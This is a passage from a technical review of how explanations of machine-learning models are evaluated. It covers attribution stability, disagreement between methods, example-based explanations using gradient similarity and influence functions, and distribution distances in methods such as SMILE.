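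Another test replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) treats high similarity between the explanations before and after this change as a bad sign, since an explanation that doesn't depend on the parameters can hardly describe them. A constant explanation fails this test even when it is correct by luck, as (3, 1) would be for the linear model.

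*The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) notes that a method that puts all the attribution on one fixed pixel would score well on the paper's main measure. The paper therefore adds a second test of how closely the explanations resemble the original images. The fixed-pixel method fails this test, but a program that traced the outlines in each photograph might pass it without using the model.

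Adding the scores brings the problem back. If the total is infidelity plus *w* times instability, a constant explanation for the example above has a total of 0.25 whatever *w* is, while the correct explanation's total grows with *w*. For a large enough *w*, the constant explanation has the lower, and therefore better, total. It is safer to set a minimum standard of faithfulness first and use stability only to choose among the methods that meet it.

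### Disagreement between methods

People often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods conflict. Most said methods conflict when they differ in the top features, the order of those features or the direction of their effects. All but one thought that attribution values from different methods were not directly comparable, which is a good reason to base similarity scores on ranks.

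Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, two of them tabular, one of news texts and one of photographs. On the news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

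These figures also need baselines. The COMPAS dataset describes criminal defendants by seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the overlap can't be below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71 for overlap but only 0.14 for rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues report higher values for overlap than for rank agreement, and at least part of that gap would appear even if the methods ranked features at random. They also found more disagreement on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, where random rankings would average 0.05 for rank agreement.

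Some explanations disagree because they measure different things. For the linear model *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the input (1, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), which makes the first feature more important. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value and gives (3, 5), which makes the second more important. Both are correct, because the gradient describes how a small change in each feature would affect the output, while Gradient × Input describes how much each feature contributed to the total.

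This simple model also predicts which methods agree. Its slope never changes, so SmoothGrad, which averages slopes, matches the gradient exactly. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, so it matches Gradient × Input if the baseline is zero. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within these two pairs and strong disagreement between them, for every model and score. Two methods can therefore agree simply because they calculate nearly the same thing, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

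*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes the rule that disagreement between methods is informative only if they define the quantity to divide among the features in the same way and use the same baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. Its protocol starts by checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. But a difference between two runs of one method with identical settings does show instability.

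In Krishna and colleagues' second study, people saw pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction, and in 68% of responses they said that the two mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose pairs with varying levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. More worryingly, in 86% of responses people resolved the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

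*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) studied models that perform about equally well on the same data and, for each model, ranked pairs of explanation methods by how much they disagreed. When disagreement was measured by overlap among top features, the rankings from different models had a correlation of about 0.65. When it was measured by signs, the correlation was as low as 0.57 on one data set, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A finding that two methods conflict on one model may therefore not hold for another model that is just as accurate.

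*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could be useful if it produces simpler models, but agreement stops being evidence of correctness once it is a training target. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) addresses the problem more directly by simulating data, so that the researchers know which features matter and can check which method is right.

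### Explanations as estimates

To say that a method is right, one needs a definition of the quantity it is supposed to find. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, proposes to define an explanation as a statistical quantity and treat the output of a method as an estimate of it. Her main example is

*I*ⱼ = E[ *D*( *s*(*X*ⱼ), *s*(*X̃*ⱼ) ) ].

*X*ⱼ is a feature, *X̃*ⱼ is a perturbed version of it, *s* is some summary of the model's output, *D* measures the difference between the two summaries, and E is the average over the data. Ghidini points out that the formula resembles older measures of variable importance.

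Suppose the model is *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. We perturb a feature by replacing a person's value with that of another person chosen at random, and *D* is the squared change in the output. The squared difference between the two values averages 2, so the true explanation is *I*₁ = 4 × 2 = 8 and *I*₂ = 2. A sample of 100 people gives estimates with standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.3. An estimate of 7.1 for the first feature would be off by 0.9, which is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

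For real data nobody knows the true value, but the bootstrap can estimate how much the explanation varies from sample to sample. Each of, say, 1,000 repetitions draws 100 people with replacement from the original 100 and recalculates the explanation. If the first feature ranks above the second in 990 repetitions, the order is unlikely to be due to who happened to be in the sample. If it does so in only 600, reporting a ranking would be misleading. This method is clearly better than stability scores, which don't distinguish a change in the model's behaviour from noise in the explanation.

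Ghidini argues that the approach unambiguously defines a wrong explanation as one that doesn't converge on the true value or isn't close enough to it. But the true value depends on how it is defined. In the example, adding a little random noise to each feature instead of swapping people's values would give much smaller numbers. The gradient and Gradient × Input could both have no error and still rank the features differently. When features are correlated, swapping one alone can also create impossible cases, such as a nucleus with a large area and a tiny perimeter, and a larger sample only makes the estimate from those cases more precise.

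The bootstrap doesn't detect a constant explanation either, since such an explanation has zero spread across resamples. Only measuring error against a known truth does, which requires simulated data or specially built test sets. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) uses such test sets to compare saliency maps with known correct ones. Good results on such data are necessary, but they may not carry over to a model with more complicated reasoning.

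Ghidini's formula also averages over many cases, so it explains the model's general behaviour. A patient who asks about her own diagnosis would need a version that keeps her features fixed. Ghidini presents no experiments, and lists problems that statistics doesn't solve, including what the explanation is for and whether people can understand it. She says that objective metrics completely remove the need for human studies, but soon adds that a good explanation might instead be a useful one and that judging usefulness may involve people, which seems right.

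### Comparison with people's reasons

Plausibility scores compare an explanation with something a person provides instead of with a second explanation. Eye tracking is the cheapest source of such data. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) rescales saliency maps and records of human gaze so that each adds up to one, then compares them using three scores. The score based on the chi-square distance gives extra weight to differences in areas that neither map marks strongly, while the other two depend more on the overall pattern. Gaze records have no negative values, so the comparison has to discard evidence against the chosen class. If a classifier rejected "wolf" because of a collar, that part of its explanation would not affect the score.

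Gaze is also an odd standard for judging reasons. People may look at an animal's face because faces attract attention, even if they identified the animal by its stripes. The drawings that Yang and colleagues used to predict people's inferences reflect people's reasons more closely.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because saliency maps are for people to interpret. This would be reasonable if the maps only had to illustrate what is in an image. But as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, plausibility can differ from faithfulness. The two differ most when the model's reasons are unlike ours, which is when we most need an explanation. A low plausibility score is still worth investigating, since it means that the model, the explanation or the human standard is unusual.

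### Whether the scores match human judgement

All these scores assume that a higher number means two explanations are more alike in a way that matters to people. The most direct test of this assumption used maps of where people are expected to look in an image, not explanations of a model. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) collected people's judgements of how visually similar such maps were and checked how often ten common scores put the maps in the same order. It found a large gap between most of the scores and human perception. The worst score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, matched people's judgements only 42.9% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

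There appears to be no comparable test for explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compares saliency maps before and after randomizing a model's parameters, uses several scores together and notes that measuring human visual perception is an active area of research. It calculates the Spearman correlation both with and without the signs of the attributions. Two maps with the same magnitudes but opposite signs have a correlation of 1 when the signs are ignored and usually a much lower one when they are included.

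*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* found that the visual design of a saliency map affects how well people think it lines up with an object. A score based only on the map's content can't reflect this effect.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with people's ratings of counterfactuals. Only one was significantly related to the overall rating, with a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, and no combination of metrics predicted the ratings reliably across data sets. Nobody should therefore present these metrics as a substitute for asking people, though the metrics may still be useful, because people can prefer an explanation that is wrong.

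Researchers could easily test the scores on saliency maps by showing people one map and two alternatives, asking which alternative gives a reason closer to that of the first map, and checking which score predicts the answers. They should include pairs like the two explanations at the start of this section, which agree on the top two features but not on the top one, because whether such pairs count as similar depends on the score.

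## Explaining a prediction by similar training examples

A similar case can also be the explanation itself. In Klyushin's nearest-neighbour diagnosis, the obvious case to show is the earlier patient whose case determined the diagnosis. A neural network doesn't retrieve training cases when it makes a prediction, so someone has to choose how to measure the relevance of each one.

### Relevance scores

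Write *z* for the new case and *z′* for a training case, each with an input and a label. Nobody knows the true label of the new case, so the scores use the model's prediction instead. The simplest scores compare two feature vectors, φ and φ′:

- negative squared distance, −‖φ − φ′‖²;
- dot product, φ · φ′ = Σ φₖφ′ₖ;
- cosine, φ · φ′ / (‖φ‖ ‖φ′‖).

The vector φ can be the raw input, which does not depend on the model, or the values a network computes in its hidden layers.

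Other scores use the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to a case's label. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on *z*, showing how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and *g′* the gradient for *z′*. If the two point the same way, a small training step on one case also lowers the loss on the other. One can compare them by their dot product, *g* · *g′*, or by their cosine. The influence function is

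*I*(*z*, *z′*) = *g* · *H*⁻¹*g′*,

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Up to a constant factor, *I* estimates how much the loss on the new case would rise if one removed *z′* and retrained the model. The Fisher kernel has the same form with a different matrix in place of *H*.

### The tests by Hanawa and colleagues

One way to evaluate such explanations is to measure how similar the examples are to the case they explain. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) defines an explanation's relevance as the average of these similarities. Like closeness scores for counterfactuals, this measure is circular when a method selects its examples by the same similarity function.

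Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, set three minimum requirements instead:

1. Replacing the trained model with a randomly initialized one should change the ranking of the training cases.
2. The top example should belong to the class that the model predicts. "This is a cat because a similar image was a dog" makes no sense.
3. The top example should share the new case's subclass. If the classes are "animal" and "vehicle", a cat should bring up a cat, not a frog.

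For the subclass test, they merged each dataset's original classes at random into two new ones, trained models on the new labels, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class. They used two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR10), two text datasets (TREC and AGNews) and two tabular datasets (Vehicle and Segment), with logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 new cases. The table gives average success rates for some of the scores.

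| Score | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87% | 74% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 58% | 28% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Influence function, cosine version | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 23% | 18% |
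| Gradient dot product | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine because it was the only score that did well on all three tests. On the first test, a score failed if its rankings before and after randomization had a correlation above 0.7 on any dataset. This threshold was lenient enough that the last-layer cosine passed with a correlation of 0.60 on Segment, although they expected chance alone to give a correlation between −0.088 and 0.088.

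### Why gradient size distorts the dot product

A dot product is the cosine multiplied by the two vectors' lengths. The new case's gradient has the same length in every comparison, so the ranking depends on the training gradient's length times the cosine. Suppose one training gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the new case's gradient, and another has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1. The second ranks higher because its length times cosine is 2, compared with 0.9 for the first, even though the second is nearly perpendicular to the new case's gradient.

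Gradients are long when the model fits a case badly, for example because it is mislabelled or very unusual. On CIFAR10, Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product kept selecting a few training images with extremely long gradients, whatever the class of the new image. Dividing by the lengths, as cosine similarity does, removes this advantage. Averaged across their detailed results, the Fisher kernel's success on the class test rises from 23% to about 96% with the cosine version.

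The correction is right for finding similar cases, but not necessarily influential ones. A strange training case may have changed the model more than a typical one, and the length of its gradient is part of the evidence for that. The influence function's 37% therefore shows only that influential cases often make poor illustrations, not that the function estimates influence badly.

### How much of the success comes from the labels

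Hanawa and colleagues explain the gradient cosine's success with a formula for logistic regression:

cos(*g*, *g′*) = cos(*r*, *r′*) cos(*x*, *x′*).

Here *x* and *x′* are the inputs, and *r* is the residual, the model's predicted probabilities minus the label written as ones and zeros. Suppose the model gives a case labelled "cancer" a probability of 0.8 for cancer and 0.2 for healthy. Its residual is (0.8 − 1, 0.2 − 0), or (−0.2, 0.2). If the model gives a case labelled "healthy" a 0.3 probability of cancer, that case's residual is (0.3, −0.3). The cosine between these residuals is −1.

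With two classes, the cosine between residuals is always 1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones. The score is then the cosine between the raw inputs, with its sign reversed for training cases from the other class, so the trained model affects the ranking only through its predicted label. The randomization test might not reveal this. If each model supplies its own prediction, the two rankings are identical when the predictions agree and reversed when they don't, so the correlation could average near zero.

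The subclass test did use two classes, and its results for logistic regression fit this account. On AGNews, the raw-input cosine found the right subclass 53% of the time and the gradient cosine 72%. On CIFAR10, the figures were 31% and 39%. Ruling out the wrong class should produce about this much improvement.

The class test is therefore unfair to the hidden-layer scores, which don't use labels. Searching only among training cases from the predicted class would give them a perfect result. The subclass test is more informative, but the table's averages for it cover different sets of models, since logistic regression has no hidden layers. On the seven neural networks alone, the cosine over all hidden layers averages 74% and the gradient cosine 72%.

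Chance accuracy also differs between datasets. CIFAR10 has ten original classes, so if the random split was even, an arbitrary image from the predicted class would have the right subclass 20% of the time. The gradient cosine reached 39% to 54%, depending on the model. AGNews has four original classes, which makes chance 50%, and the gradient cosine reached 65% and 72%. The task is harder when several examples are shown. On CIFAR10, the ten images ranked highest by the gradient cosine all had the right subclass in at most 6% of cases.

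Passing the class test can make a bad model look good. Logistic regression classified only 35% of CIFAR10 images correctly, but the gradient cosine found a training image from the predicted class essentially every time, so wrong predictions also came with examples that seemed to support them.

### Tests on larger models

The influence function and Fisher kernel were already too slow to run on the largest network in these experiments, which had 2.2 million parameters, and language models have billions. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data, had to leave out an approximate influence function called EKFAC for models with 8 billion parameters. Compression has since helped a method called LoRIF bring gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes LoRIF and builds on its compact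 format, which stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024.

Researchers can compute gradient similarity without knowing what it measures. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the content of a question from the form of its answer. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and computer code, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice from A to D, or structured data. They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

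For each pair of datasets, they then averaged the gradient cosines between examples from one and examples from the other. To correct for noise, they divided this average by √(*c*₁*c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average cosines within each dataset. If examples have an average cosine of 0.04 across two datasets and 0.1 within each, the corrected value is 0.4. Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, datasets with the same kind of answer but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different kinds of answer had a cosine near zero, as did datasets that shared neither.

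The residual term in the formula for logistic regression may explain this, since it compares outputs, not inputs. Shared words can't be the whole reason. Kim and colleagues left out the parameters that represent individual words, and answers from A to D still aligned with answers from 1 to 4.

The same preference appears in LESS, a method that selects training data by gradient cosine. When its target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the share of examples with single-letter answers was 3.7 times as large in its selection as in the available data. Kim and colleagues accept that such examples may improve test scores. But they could mislead as explanations, because a user who sees a geography question beside a chemistry question may look for a shared topic when the two have only a multiple-choice format in common.

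These results are averages over whole datasets, but an explanation shows only the top few examples. The average cosine similarity between two datasets could be near zero even if a few pairs match closely. Kim and colleagues' experiment therefore casts doubt on the idea that similar gradients mean similar content, but it doesn't measure how often the top example is about the right subject. A version of the subclass test with mixed answer formats would measure that.

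The choice of score also affects how training documents are ranked. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds. Agreement between different kinds varied by task but was stable across models.

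Earlier work found that very different methods perform about equally well in applications. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even if they disagree on the full ranking. They test this by drawing random pairs of documents and predicting one method's preference from the difference between another method's scores. However, their predictor has only one adjustable weight, so it can only learn whether to follow or reverse the other method's order. Apart from ties and sampling noise, its accuracy is therefore (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation over all documents. An accuracy of 60%, for example, is equivalent to a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, so the test can't distinguish agreement on pairs from agreement on the full ranking.

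With so little agreement, an explanation has to specify which kind of similarity it reports. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training documents that the model's own encoder represents as closest to the case, and explicitly does not claim that they caused the output. This standard is modest but defensible. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) notes that methods that compare representations need less computation than gradient-based ones but depend heavily on the chosen feature space, and proposes a new representation to improve them.

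### Hüllermeier's objection

Even a well-chosen example may explain little. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, points out that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't see why it counts as similar. A good similarity function may have to weight features unequally and let the importance of one depend on another, which makes the function harder to understand. The explanation then relies on a similarity function that is itself a black box.

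He also asks how similar an example must be to explain a prediction. Suppose a classifier puts a mathematics journal in category B, and its editor asks why it isn't in A. The developer points to a similar journal that is also in B. The editor's journal is slightly better on most criteria, and the example doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to justify an A.

Hüllermeier notes that showing several neighbours and their classes gives some idea of how reliable a prediction is. One could also report how often, in past cases, an example this similar had the correct class. That would give the similarity score a meaning, but the editor still wouldn't know which differences matter.

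### Analogies between pairs

Hüllermeier proposes comparing the differences between examples. Suppose journal *a* is in category A and journal *b* is in B, and they differ only in that *a* publishes 100 more articles a year. Journal *c*, also in A, differs from the editor's journal *d* in the same way. The analogy "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*" suggests that *d* belongs in B, and shows the editor that a difference of 100 articles a year can change a journal's category.

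For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, one measure of how well the analogy holds is

*v* = 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)|

if the two differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The overall degree is the average over the features. If the differences are 0.10 and 0.10 on one feature and 0.05 and 0.02 on another, the degrees are 1 and 0.97, for an average of 0.985. The rule about signs makes the measure unstable near zero. Changing the 0.02 to −0.01 lowers the average to 0.5, though the journals have hardly changed.

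Hüllermeier illustrates the idea with 172 journals rated on five criteria, such as citations and number of articles. To explain why one journal is in category C, he finds a journal in A and two in B that form an analogy with it to a degree of about 0.98. The journals needn't resemble each other closely, so there are far more possible explanations. He counts this as an advantage, since a journal may have no near neighbour. But the 171 other journals form about 4.9 million ordered triples, and some will fit well by chance. Others may support a different category, so a single analogy is weak evidence unless the developer also reports which categories the other best-fitting analogies support.

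Analogies also assume that equal differences have equal effects, which fails for categories with a cutoff. If journals need a total score of 0.7 for an A, the difference between 0.75 and 0.65 changes the category but the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 doesn't. An analogy between these pairs would fit perfectly but wrongly predict that the journal scoring 0.85 misses an A. Analogies are safer when the model predicts which of two journals ranks higher, because the explanation is then about the difference between them. Hüllermeier describes his evidence as anecdotal and calls for a user study.

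### Explaining the similarity score

Another reply to the objection is to explain the score directly. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, approximate a black-box distance near a given pair of inputs by

*d*(*x*, *y*) ≈ (*x* − *y*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *y*).

They make many slightly altered copies of the pair and fit the matrix *A* to the distances the black box gives for those copies. The diagonal of *A* shows how much a difference in one feature adds to the distance. The other entries show how differences interact, which an attribution that treats each word separately can't represent. For "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", the black box gives a distance of 0.38. "Harp" and "keyboard" each appear in only one sentence, which adds to the distance, but the interaction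 between them subtracts some, presumably because both are instruments.

They also search for analogous pairs. A good pair has nearly the same black-box distance as the original pair, differs in a similar direction in an embedding space, and is unlike the other pairs selected. For two sentences about logging and fishing, one of which mentions an extra scheme, the search finds two sentences about Singapore's trade, one of which adds that Singapore is a small city-state. The two pairs share no topic, but in each, one sentence gives more context than the other.

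For images, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, break the score down into concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few of many components, splits each image's embedding into a weighted sum of concept vectors. The importance of a concept is the fall in similarity when one removes it from the first image, plus the fall when one removes it from the second:

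*e*ₖ = [*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*₋ₖ, *b*)] + [*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *b*₋ₖ)].

Here *f* is the similarity function, *a* and *b* are the embeddings, and *a*₋ₖ is *a* without concept *k*. Suppose two shirts have weights of 2 and 3 for stripes, and only the first has a weight for a neckline. If the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of the embeddings is 6. Removing the stripes from either shirt lowers the dot product to 0, so stripes have an importance of 12 and the neckline has none.

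People still have to name the concepts by looking at the image patches that activate them most. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the top concept was stripes, but another of the top five seemed to be the contrast between garment and background. Users need to know this because it means that part of the similarity has nothing to do with the clothes.

Roberts and colleagues tested whether the importances contain enough information to recover the similarity score. A linear regression on 1,500 concepts explained 94% of the variance in cosine similarity and 87% in Euclidean distance, compared with 74% and 63% for a method based on image gradients. But for a dot product, they prove that the importances always add up to twice the score if the concepts rebuild the embeddings exactly. The proof doesn't require the concepts to mean anything, so the raw coordinates of an embedding, which no person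 could interpret, would pass the test equally well. Good recovery therefore shows that little information is missing, but doesn't show that people can understand the explanation. Roberts and colleagues say that user studies are still needed.

Hüllermeier asks why two cases are similar and how similar is enough. Concept importances are more useful for answering the first question than the second. An editor or a doctor could learn that stripes or nuclear area account for most of a similarity score of 0.8 and still not know whether 0.8 is high enough to justify the prediction.

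### What people learn from examples

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues ran a user study in which 41 people, mostly with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, predicted whether the black box would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Each person answered 30 questions about ten pairs of sentences, with explanations from five methods. People predicted significantly better with the analogies or the full matrix *A* than with the other three methods, one of which selects typical examples. The difference between the best two was not significant.

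This measures user fidelity, but the displays revealed much of the answer. Participants saw the black box's distance for each analogous pair, and the method had picked those pairs partly because their distances were close to the correct answer. For the harp and the keyboard, the three analogies have distances of 0.40, 0.19 and 0.59, which average 0.39, and the correct answer is 0.38. Someone could do well by averaging the numbers without reading any of the sentences. The explanations based on *A* also included an estimate of the distance. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues report further evidence that participants used their judgement, but the study had no group that saw only the numbers, which would have shown whether they did.

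Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which similar cases gave users more confidence in a classifier's predictions than a list of contributing features did. This confidence is only useful if it falls when the model is wrong. In Yang, Vong and colleagues' 2021 experiment, example photographs didn't help people predict mistakes, even though the photographs came from both of the categories in question. Examples drawn only from the predicted class, as the class test requires, would presumably give people even less reason to suspect an error.

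## Distances between distributions in attributions, prototypes and counterfactuals

One similar training example can't show how varied its class is or whether the example is typical of it. Answering these questions requires comparing whole collections of cases, using a distance between distributions. Klyushin's p-statistic is one way to compare samples, but researchers in explainable AI more often use the Wasserstein distance or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

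### The two distances

The Wasserstein distance treats two distributions as piles of earth. It measures the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For a single feature, this is the area between two curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*.

*F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*) are the shares of the two distributions at or below *x*. Suppose half the nuclei in one scrape have an area of 4 and half an area of 6, while in another scrape half have an area of 2 and half an area of 8. Both means are 5, so comparing them shows no difference. The Wasserstein distance is 2, because matching the first distribution to the second requires changing every nucleus's area by 2.

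The MMD needs a kernel *k*, a function that returns a high number for similar values. It compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x′*) + E *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* and *x′* come from the first distribution, *y* and *y′* from the second, and E is the average. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/4), the three averages for the two scrapes are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.19, so MMD² is 0.80.

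The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD measures. Replacing the 4 in the formula with 400 makes the kernel ten times as wide and lowers MMD² for the same scrapes to 0.001. With the kernel *k*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, the MMD is the difference in means, which is zero here.

The two distances also behave differently when distributions are far apart. Adding 100 to every area in the first scrape gives a Wasserstein distance of 100 from the original distribution, and adding 1,000 gives a distance of 1,000. With the first Gaussian kernel, MMD² is 1.37 in both cases, because values that far apart have a similarity of zero.

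### The difficulty with many features

Both distances become harder to use as the number of features grows. With 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random people are about 45 units apart, and nearly all pairs are between 42 and 48 apart. If we draw two samples of 100 people from this distribution, the best pairing usually leaves everybody more than 40 units from their match, so the estimated Wasserstein distance is above 40 although the true distance is zero. Shifting one feature by three standard deviations in one sample raises the typical distance to people in the other by only 0.1. A Gaussian kernel has the same problem because it gives nearly every pair of people the same similarity.

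Measuring each feature separately and adding up the distances avoids this problem but, like Klyushin and Golubeva's feature-by-feature comparison, misses how features vary together.

Researchers can also use the data to choose the kernel. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, pick the kernel that gives a two-sample test the greatest estimated power. The kernel has to be chosen on different data from the test, or the test will too often find a difference where none exists. For images, researchers often compare a neural network's internal features instead of pixels. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) propose an MMD of this kind, the Kernel Inception Distance, in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. It can't detect differences that the network's features don't capture.

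### SMILE

Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, use these distances to modify LIME. For a table of features, their method has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by adding random noise.
2. Surround the input and each copy with a small cloud of further copies, using less noise.
3. Average the model's predictions over each cloud.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance *W* between each copy's cloud and the input's cloud, and give the copy the weight exp(−*W*²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
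5. Fit a weighted linear regression to the averaged predictions. Its coefficients are the attributions.

LIME has no clouds. It uses one prediction per copy and weights each copy by its Euclidean or cosine distance from the input.

In SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations), the statistical distance probably matters less than averaging the predictions. If two clouds of points have the same shape, the Wasserstein distance between them on one feature is exactly the distance between their centres. For tabular data, SMILE's weights should therefore be close to those from an ordinary distance between points, plus some sampling noise. Averaging the predictions, however, smooths out sudden jumps in the model's output. Adding the averaging to LIME without changing LIME's distance would show how much each part contributes.

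The choice of distance matters more in other cases. SMILE can also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 1 for any two clouds that don't overlap, so all distant copies get the same weight. For images, LIME hides patches and compares lists of which patches are visible, while SMILE compares the images themselves. If SMILE compares their distributions of pixel values, blacking out a black dog hardly changes the distribution, so that copy gets nearly full weight.

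The tests define "better" in different ways. In a simple model of illness, SMILE and SHAP matched people's estimates of how much each symptom mattered, while LIME gave fever and cough negative values. In a stability test with 20 repetitions, SMILE, SHAP and BayLIME, a variant of LIME, gave stable results, but LIME did not. The model was a known formula whose slopes at the test point are about 11, 11, 18, 5 and 5. Aslansefat and colleagues could have checked the attributions against these slopes, but they report only stability.

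Aslansefat and colleagues also tried an attack that makes explanation methods highlight an irrelevant feature. That feature received 99.6% of the total attribution from LIME, 32.1% from SMILE and 24.9% from SHAP. They say at one point that SMILE resists attacks better than LIME and SHAP, but SHAP resisted this attack better than SMILE.

The numerical results for images come from one photograph of a dog. SMILE scored 0.583 and LIME 0.508 on coverage of the dog, with a penalty for highlighting the background. When the score also counted the strength of the highlighting, LIME was slightly ahead, at 0.0289 to 0.0282. Both scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. SMILE took four to five minutes on this picture and LIME took about one.

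Later versions apply the method to other data. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses the Word Mover's Distance, a Wasserstein distance in which replacing one word with another adds more distance the further apart their embeddings are. Replacing "worried" with "alarmed" therefore adds little, which suits explanations of text. But the measure ignores word order, so the distance between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is zero.

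*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) explains predictions of crime in Hull, house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing in Chicago. It changes either the features of places or their locations, and tests the linear model on combinations of changes that model has not seen. The linear model explained 91% to 99% of the weighted variance in the predictions when features were changed, and 84% to 91% when locations were changed. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the original tests, although it covers only these kinds of change. The results don't show that the Wasserstein weights helped, because the robustness checks vary the linear model, the number of copies and the noise, but not the distance.

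Mohammadi and Aslansefat add up one-feature distances and acknowledge that the sum is not a true multivariate distance. For locations, the sum compares east–west and north–south positions separately. If some houses moved from the south-west corner of a city to the north-west, and the same number moved from the north-east to the south-east, the measured distance would be zero.

### Attribution from the data distribution

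LIME, SMILE and the usual versions of SHAP query the model on artificial inputs. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object that a model's behaviour on inputs it would never receive is irrelevant. They propose defining an attribution as valid only if the distribution of real data supports it, which rules out explanations built from artificial cases.

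Their own method, DFAX, sorts real cases by the class the model predicts for them. The attribution of feature *s* for a case *x* is

*I*(*x*, *s*) = *K*ₛ(*x* | predicted class) − *K*ₛ(*x* | all other classes),

where *K*ₛ is the average kernel similarity between *x* and the cases in a group, using feature *s* alone. Suppose a patient's nuclear area has an average similarity of 0.6 to the areas of patients the model calls ill and 0.1 to those of the rest. Area then gets an attribution of 0.5. A feature gets a high score if its value is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere.

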